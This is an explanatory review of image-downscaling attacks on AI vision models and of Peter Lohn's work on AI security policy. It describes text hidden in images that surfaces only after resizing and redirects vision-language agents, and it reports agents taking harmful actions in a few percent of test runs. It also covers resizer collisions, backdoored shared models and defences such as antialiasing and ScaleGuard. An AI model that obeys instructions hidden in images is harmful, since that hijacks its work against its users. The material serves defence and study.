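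| Size after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 by 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 by 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 by 336 | 5.60% |

Lohn's attack depends on a few pixels that line up with the sampling grid of one target size, and averaging dilutes them. Here the text is part of the scene's coarse pattern of light and dark. Averaging, like squinting, removes the fine texture that obscures this pattern and leaves the pattern itself. The text doesn't depend on a sampling grid, so disturbing the grid or changing which pixels the resizer reads won't remove it.

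Generic image transformations barely helped. In a separate test on 100 pictures and one model, the attack succeeded 68 per cent of the time with no defence. Area scaling, a median filter, blurring, JPEG compression followed by area scaling, and random masking each left the success rate between 67 and 69 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues' ScaleGuard check did better. It compares the 512-pixel picture with nine smaller versions, at three sizes and with three resizing methods, and rejects the picture if text appears consistently in the small versions but not in the large one. On 70 attack pictures, it cut the attack's success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 per cent. After the attacker had one round of training against the check, ScaleGuard still cut the success rate from 42.5 to 15.0 per cent on 40 new pictures. It rejected none of the 70 harmless pictures in the first test, but with so few pictures, the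 true false-alarm rate could still be around 4 per cent. It has to process ten versions of every upload, and Zhao and colleagues did not report how long that takes.

Based on the table, a simpler precaution may be to shrink pictures less. Zhao and colleagues chose 64 by 64 as a stress test and don't assume that commercial models work at that size. They also measured what models could read at full size but did not test whether people would notice the text.

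An AI agent can notice a hidden instruction without obeying it. When Zhao and colleagues had two agents browse web pages containing the pictures, Gemini-3-Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 68 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 30 per cent. They took a harmful action in only 4.0 and 3.7 per cent of cases, compared with 2.3 and 1.7 per cent in the baseline runs, a difference of five or six cases out of 300. The agents in this test were hard to hijack, but Trail of Bits' demonstration shows how much harm one successful attack can do when the model can access the user's data without safeguards.

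### Different pictures that become identical

Shrinking a picture can also hide something from the model without putting anything in its place. A resizer that averages two neighbouring pixels gives the same result for 100 and 100 as for 120 and 80. Cakiroglu and colleagues proved that for every resizer that shrinks pictures using whole-number arithmetic, as many do for speed, some changes to the pixels leave the result exactly the same. Whether such a change is small enough to keep the pixel values between black and white depends on the scaling ratio and the resizing method.

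In one example, two pictures differ in that one contains three marks and the other contains two. After both are shrunk by a factor of 2, the files are identical bit for bit, so no model can tell which one it received, however long it reasons. All 45 such pairs made for three vision-language models matched exactly after shrinking.

Averaging with equal weights does not prevent this. Cakiroglu and colleagues found such differences for Pillow's box filter, which is equivalent to area scaling at whole-number ratios, at every ratio where they could reproduce the library's arithmetic exactly. This is consistent with the finding that area scaling resists downscaling attacks, because those attacks try to give the model content the attacker chose, whereas these pairs involve the loss of something a person can see. But a defender who needs a model to count marks or read small print cannot assume that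 a resizer that resists attacks also preserves every visible detail.

The method worked only for the 17 configurations with whole-number ratios, out of 20 bicubic configurations that Cakiroglu and colleagues screened. None of the 200 ordinary benchmark pictures they tried had a suitable size, so they resized them all to fit. With marks of moderate contrast, 48 produced matching pairs, and the marks were clearly legible in only 8. Saving a picture as a JPEG before it reaches the model can also break the match. The team did not test OpenCV or TensorFlow.

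With a preview of the model's input, the user would see the text appear or the third mark vanish. The same precaution applies beyond resizing. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe a similar mismatch in photo files that hold both a standard and a high-dynamic-range (HDR) version of a picture. Automated systems often read the standard version while people see the HDR one. The researchers recommend comparing the two versions or giving the user and the model the same verified one.

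## The paper's place in Lohn's work on AI security

Attackers have long exploited programs by giving them malicious input. Lohn compares downscaling attacks with two of the best-known examples, SQL injection and cross-site scripting. SQL is a language for querying databases. Carelessly written websites build a query by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so typing Smith on a login page might retrieve the record where the name is 'Smith'. An attacker instead types a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then a condition that is always true. The database treats the addition as part of the query and returns every record. In cross-site scripting, the attacker posts a comment containing program code. The website sends the comment to other visitors, whose browsers run the code as if it were the site's own.

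Both attacks work because software executes something it should have handled as data. Websites defend themselves partly by sanitizing input, which means cleaning or restructuring untrusted input before processing it. Such attacks still cause high-profile breaches, but sanitization has made them harder. Lohn argues that machine learning is at an earlier stage, where people are still learning which attacks are possible and "what it even means to sanitize inputs". He expects researchers to find more attacks of this kind.

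### A resizer can be repaired

The comparison to SQL injection is loose in one respect. A downscaling attack doesn't turn data into a command, since the shark is a picture throughout. The hidden instructions that Trail of Bits later delivered to Gemini are a closer match, because the model followed text that it should have treated only as data.

The two attacks are more alike in how programmers can stop them. A web programmer can send the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so nothing the visitor types can change the query. Antialiasing is a similar fix, because it doesn't have to recognise a malicious picture, and a defender can test it directly.

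A trained model has no equivalent line of code to correct, because its errors come from many parameters that training has adjusted to fit the data. In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) describe the winning entry in a competition to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples. Its extra training used more than a billion images and cut accuracy from 79 to 62 per cent, yet altered pictures still fooled the system more than half the time. Antialiasing, by contrast, lowered the accuracy of Lohn's classifiers by only about 2 percentage points. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that more than a decade of research in the wider field had not produced a reliable defence against adversarial attacks.

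### Limiting the damage from errors

Lohn had already worked on this harder problem. According to CSET, Lohn led research on cybersecurity and AI at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, after a doctorate in electrical engineering and several years in materials science and nanotechnology. One result was a paper by Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*. Lohn thanks Gavin Hartnett, among others, in the downscaling paper.

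Hartnett and colleagues assumed that nobody could fully protect a modern high-resolution image classifier, so they added a step after the classifier to make its mistakes less harmful. The step weights the harm each label would do if it were wrong by the classifier's probabilities, then selects the label with the lowest expected harm rather than the most probable one. A tumour that is probably benign may then be labelled "malignant", because missing a cancer does far more harm than a false alarm.

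They tried this on ImageNet, arbitrarily treating 100 of the 1,000 categories as sensitive. Mistaking a sensitive object for an insensitive one carried a penalty of 200 units, and other mistakes carried penalties between 1 and 5. Under an attack designed to cause high-penalty errors, the extra step made disastrous mistakes rarer and cut the average penalty per picture from 13.94 to 3.50, but it also lowered accuracy from 60.1 to 49.2 per cent. The defender has to decide in advance how bad each mistake would be.

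A month before the downscaling paper, Lohn's *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) examined errors that occur without an attacker. The best ImageNet classifiers of the time mislabelled more than one picture in a hundred. Aviation's least demanding safety level allows about one failure in a thousand hours, so a classifier that handles ten pictures a second would need to be right 99.999997 per cent of the time to meet it. Lohn concluded that engineers should build systems that can withstand the failure of their AI components. By that standard, fixing the resizer is not enough, since InceptionV3 with antialiasing still mislabelled 15 per cent of clean pictures.

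In December 2020, two months after calling the defence against downscaling attacks trivial, Lohn warned policymakers in the primer *Hacking AI* that machine learning's vulnerabilities "are hard to fix". Lohn compared them to hardware flaws, which are notoriously difficult to repair. The two judgements are compatible because the primer is mainly about weaknesses in what models learn. But it never mentions the downscaling attack, so a policymaker who read only the primer would not learn that some attacks on AI have a simple and effective remedy.

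In its main demonstration, an adversarial example, Lohn made small changes to a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University, that made a classifier 99.9 per cent sure it showed a triceratops. Each version of the attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. Lohn's main advice is to protect the system around the model. For example, a car whose vision system misreads an altered stop sign as a speed limit can still stop because its laser detects crossing traffic or because other cars are stopping.

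Redundancy of this kind helps against a downscaling attack only if the backup does not share the weakness. Adding a second classifier with a different input size may not be enough, because one file can hide a different picture for each classifier, as in Lohn's shark and boat example.

### Weaknesses in shared tools

Lohn returns to the downscaling attack in *Poison in the Well* (2021), a brief on the code, datasets and trained models that machine-learning developers share. A photograph of Georgetown's campus again becomes a triceratops, this time when software shrinks it. Lohn attributes the attack to how programmers wrote the libraries, rather than to the model's design or training, and suggests that other core components may have similar weaknesses.

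Developers rely on far more code than they write. When Google rebuilt its translation software around neural networks, the program shrank from 500,000 lines to 500, but those 500 lines depended on TensorFlow, which had 2.5 million. In early 2021, the main distribution service for Python code recorded about 4 million TensorFlow downloads a month. An unsafe default in such a library can therefore end up in many products whose developers never chose it.

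The brief also covers deliberate sabotage. In 2018 an attacker stole the password of the developer of SSH Decorator, a library for securing connections between computers, and altered the code to send out users' secret keys. Datasets and trained models are harder to inspect than code, and someone who downloads a model may have no way to tell whether it contains a hidden trigger that will make it misbehave.

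Lohn recommends that the US government pay researchers to find attacks before adversaries do, set up teams to attack its own machine-learning systems, and fund repairs to shared tools. He also recommends that it identify the most critical components and keep trusted copies of them, each with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

Fingerprints would help against sabotage but not against the downscaling attack. They can confirm that a copy of TensorFlow is genuine, but the genuine version leaves antialiasing off by default. Finding that weakness requires testing the software with its default settings. Lohn also wants experts to evaluate the security of the trusted copies, which could include such a test.

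### Who needs to know about a flaw

Lohn and Hoffman argue that vulnerability disclosure needs to change for machine learning. In conventional software, a researcher who finds a vulnerability usually tells the vendor, who issues a patch. Patches for machine learning may be expensive and only partly effective, so many systems will remain vulnerable. For example, OpenAI found a bug in the training data for its language model GPT-3 but decided that the problem did not justify retraining at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. Models that adapt to their users can also develop flaws that affect only one person. Published attacks often work less well in practice than in the laboratory.

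They therefore want researchers to tell users as well as vendors, and to publish ways of reducing the risk even when no patch exists. They also favour releasing working attack code more readily, because users may need it to test their own versions of a model. They consider this code less dangerous than attack code for ordinary software because it fails so often.

*Securing AI* does not use the downscaling attack, though it lists preprocessing among the protections that deserve more research. The attack is an exception to much of the paper's argument. It is easy to remedy, and the same file works against any system that shrinks pictures to the same size by the same vulnerable method. The attack code is also short and reliable, which weakens the case for publishing it freely. Lohn and Hoffman acknowledge exceptions to each of the differences they describe.

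Their expectation that users will have to do more of the work fits the downscaling attack. TensorFlow's default is still vulnerable, so each developer has to know about the problem and change the setting. The function behaves as documented, which makes it harder to treat the default as a bug. Changing the default would also change the results of existing programs.

Other researchers have asked how to share information about such weaknesses. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, conducted a thought experiment about giving machine-learning flaws the kind of identifiers that ordinary software vulnerabilities have. They found no clear line of communication between the academics who study these flaws and the people who run the systems. Dempsey and Grotto (2021), in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, put more emphasis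 on using existing policies. They argue that too many organisations adopting AI are unaware of its weaknesses and that ordinary disclosure and management could make them more alert. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) adds that it may take statistical evidence to establish a problem with a model, since one wrong answer proves little about a classifier that is often wrong. A resizing flaw is easier to establish because a single test can show that a resizer skips pixels.

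Lohn helped organise a workshop on these questions, which led to a report by Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. The report warns that AI vulnerabilities may not fit the usual definition of a flaw that a patch can fix (quoted in Gilbert + Tobin, *Why your current cybersecurity policies won't cover you for AI*). It also found that most knowledge of these weaknesses came from laboratories, and that nobody knew the full extent of the vulnerabilities in deployed systems.

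### Whether defenders can keep up

Lohn's recent work is about how AI will affect attacks on all kinds of computer systems. Lohn served as a director for emerging technology on the National Security Council staff in 2023 and now leads CSET's CyberAI Project, according to a biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, 2026). In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict. Lohn then considered how AI might change each of them, and identified 44 expected effects but no overall winner.

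In a shorter brief, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) expects AI to make systems more secure as long as defenders can keep pace with the discovery of new vulnerabilities. He recommends more funding for software that mathematicians can prove secure and for ways to install patches without shutting systems down. He also asks AI developers to value reliability over originality, because a faulty patch can do as much damage as an attack.

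To examine the effect of scale, Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, used a set of simple mathematical models. An ordinary computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, uses the same method every time, so a defence that stops one copy will usually stop them all. AI agents might each try something different. In Lohn's May 2026 version, a target has n defences, and p is the probability that any one of them fails against a given attack. An attack succeeds only if every defence fails. The probability L that at least one of N attacks succeeds is therefore:

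L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If a target has ten defences that each fail 43 per cent of the time, five attacks have about a one in a thousand chance of causing a breach. The target needs 25 defences to keep the risk that low against a million attacks, because each extra defence multiplies the number of attacks it can withstand by about 2.3.

This result depends on the defences failing independently, which is doubtful if they share software. If one attack in a million exploits a flaw common to every defence, a million attacks have at least a 63 per cent chance of causing a breach, however many defences there are. Lohn also notes that some systems, such as a website exposed to SQL injection, have few defences. An image service that passes uploads straight to a vulnerable resizer is in a similar position.

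In another version of the model, defences only have to delay attackers until someone notices them. The outcome depends on how quickly defenders detect an attack compared with how quickly attackers get through each defence. If the two speeds match, 21 defences keep the risk from a million attacks below one in a thousand. If only the attackers become twice as fast, those 21 defences will almost certainly fail. Speeding up both sides is much less dangerous, because it only allows more attacks in the same time.

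Lohn also considers attackers who learn from failure. A defence they have broken stays broken for them, but every attempt risks detection. In one example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences that take about 20 attempts each to break, with a 5 per cent chance of detection per attempt. The risk of a breach is just under 5 per cent. Doubling the number of attackers would raise it to about 9 per cent, while doubling the detection rate would cut it to roughly one in a hundred million. But if the detection rate fell to 0.5 per cent, each attacker would have about a 24 per cent chance of success, and a breach would be practically certain. Defenders who don't know what an attack looks like are more likely to have a detection rate that low.

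The model also assumes that when defenders catch an attacker, they can see which defences failed and repair them all. That is reasonable for a stolen password or an unsafe resizer, but much less so for a trained model, because the fixes that Lohn and Hoffman describe are partial and expensive.

Other researchers disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects defenders to benefit, because AI is better at detection than at deception. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that new developments may favour attackers, who need to succeed only once. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, suggest a way to reconcile these views. In their models, growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later, so which side benefits depends partly on how much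 each has already invested.

The spread of skill may matter as much as the number of attacks. In a 2025 pilot survey described in GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite-level attack code. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related argument about organisations that are slow to modernise. Attacks used to need scarce human experts at most stages, and AI could remove that limit. Lohn notes that smaller organisations cannot afford large security teams or the most talented staff, so they may struggle to add as many defences as the model requires.
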